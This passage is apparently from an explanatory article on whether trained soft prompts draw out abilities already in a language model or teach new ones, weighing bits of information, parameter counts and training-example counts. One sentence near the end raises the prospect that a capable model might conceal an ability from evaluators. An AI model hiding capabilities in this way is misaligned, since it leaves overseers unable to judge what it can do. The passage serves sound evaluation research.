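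They also explain why one example can have such a large effect. Suppose a model is undecided between 1,024 possible tasks, and an example fits only one of them. That example removes ten bits of uncertainty about the task, even if its label is only "yes" or "no" and adds at most one bit to the measure. This works only if the right task is among the candidates, so success after one or two examples is evidence for elicitation.

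Learning the answer format produces a quick early gain that doesn't reflect ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. For a similar reason, the pathfinding results should be compared with a baseline that has learned only the six letters.

They also report that methods that train few parameters start to fall behind full fine-tuning once the information per trained parameter passes a certain level, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. If the same levels applied to soft prompts, a 20-vector prompt would start to fall behind at roughly 800 to 8,000 bits in elicitation and above 82,000 bits in teaching. Its measured capacity of about 90,000 bits leaves room for both.

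Excess description length has a practical weakness as a measure for soft prompts, because slow training also increases it. Nordby trained the prompts for ordinary text on about 15 million tokens. If the loss during training had averaged only 0.01 above its final value, the excess description length would exceed 220,000 bits. A single vector for the smallest Pythia model can store at most 16,384 bits at full precision. A high value may therefore reflect a slow optimiser rather than a prompt that taught the model a lot.

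*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a simpler criterion, the smallest number of trained parameters that closes a given part of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters could close up to half of the gap, but closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. A single vector of width 4,096 and a 20-vector prompt both fall within the higher range. Ten to 100 parameters are probably too few to hold a new skill, but soft prompts of ordinary length have far more, so their size alone is weak evidence of elicitation.

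Other researchers count training examples. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 family on 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The version with 32 billion parameters recovered much of the ability to reason through problems, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. Since every version trained on the same solutions, the solutions can't have supplied the whole ability. The larger model may have had a latent skill already, or it may just learn more from each example. The 29 examples may also contain a lot of information, because one worked solution can run to thousands of tokens.

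### The case for elicitation, and its gaps

There is a very strong case that soft prompts elicit broad abilities the model already has. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 16 billion bits of knowledge, while a 20-vector prompt adds at most about 90,000 bits, or 0.0006% as much. Answering varied questions in English takes a vocabulary, a grammar and a large stock of facts, which can't all fit in the prompt. The failure of prefixes on GPT-2 with random weights and the flat losses on ordinary text fit this well.

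Evaluators usually want to know whether a model has a narrow piece of knowledge, such as a particular procedure, and that fits easily into a soft prompt. One vector can make Llama-3.1-8B recite 1,568 tokens, about the length of a detailed set of instructions. If an evaluator trains a soft prompt on answers that contain the procedure, the model may succeed because the prompt now contains it too. Testing on new questions won't reveal this if the same procedure answers all of them.

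An evaluator can limit the problem by restricting the training data instead of the prompt. The labels on a hundred yes-or-no examples contain at most 100 bits of information, however many vectors the prompt has. If the prompted model then does well on varied new questions, most of the ability almost certainly came from the weights. The chess prompts, by contrast, were trained on 28 million tokens of games.

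Nordby also makes a practical argument that partly avoids the question of where an ability comes from. Hand-written prompts can miss an ability, and a capable model might conceal one. Gradient descent through the weights can use mechanisms that a person typing prompts would never find. Someone worried about misuse may care mainly that a frozen model and a small file of vectors can do something dangerous together. This is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't show what the model could do without the vectors.

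An evaluator could help tell the explanations apart by training prompts of increasing length on both the real task and a made-up one with the same inputs but an arbitrary rule. Li and colleagues made this comparison at a single length. If five vectors were enough for the real parts of speech but the random ones needed 200, the five-vector prompt would be too small to hold a dictionary of words and their parts of speech, and GPT-2's own knowledge of grammar would be the best explanation of its success.
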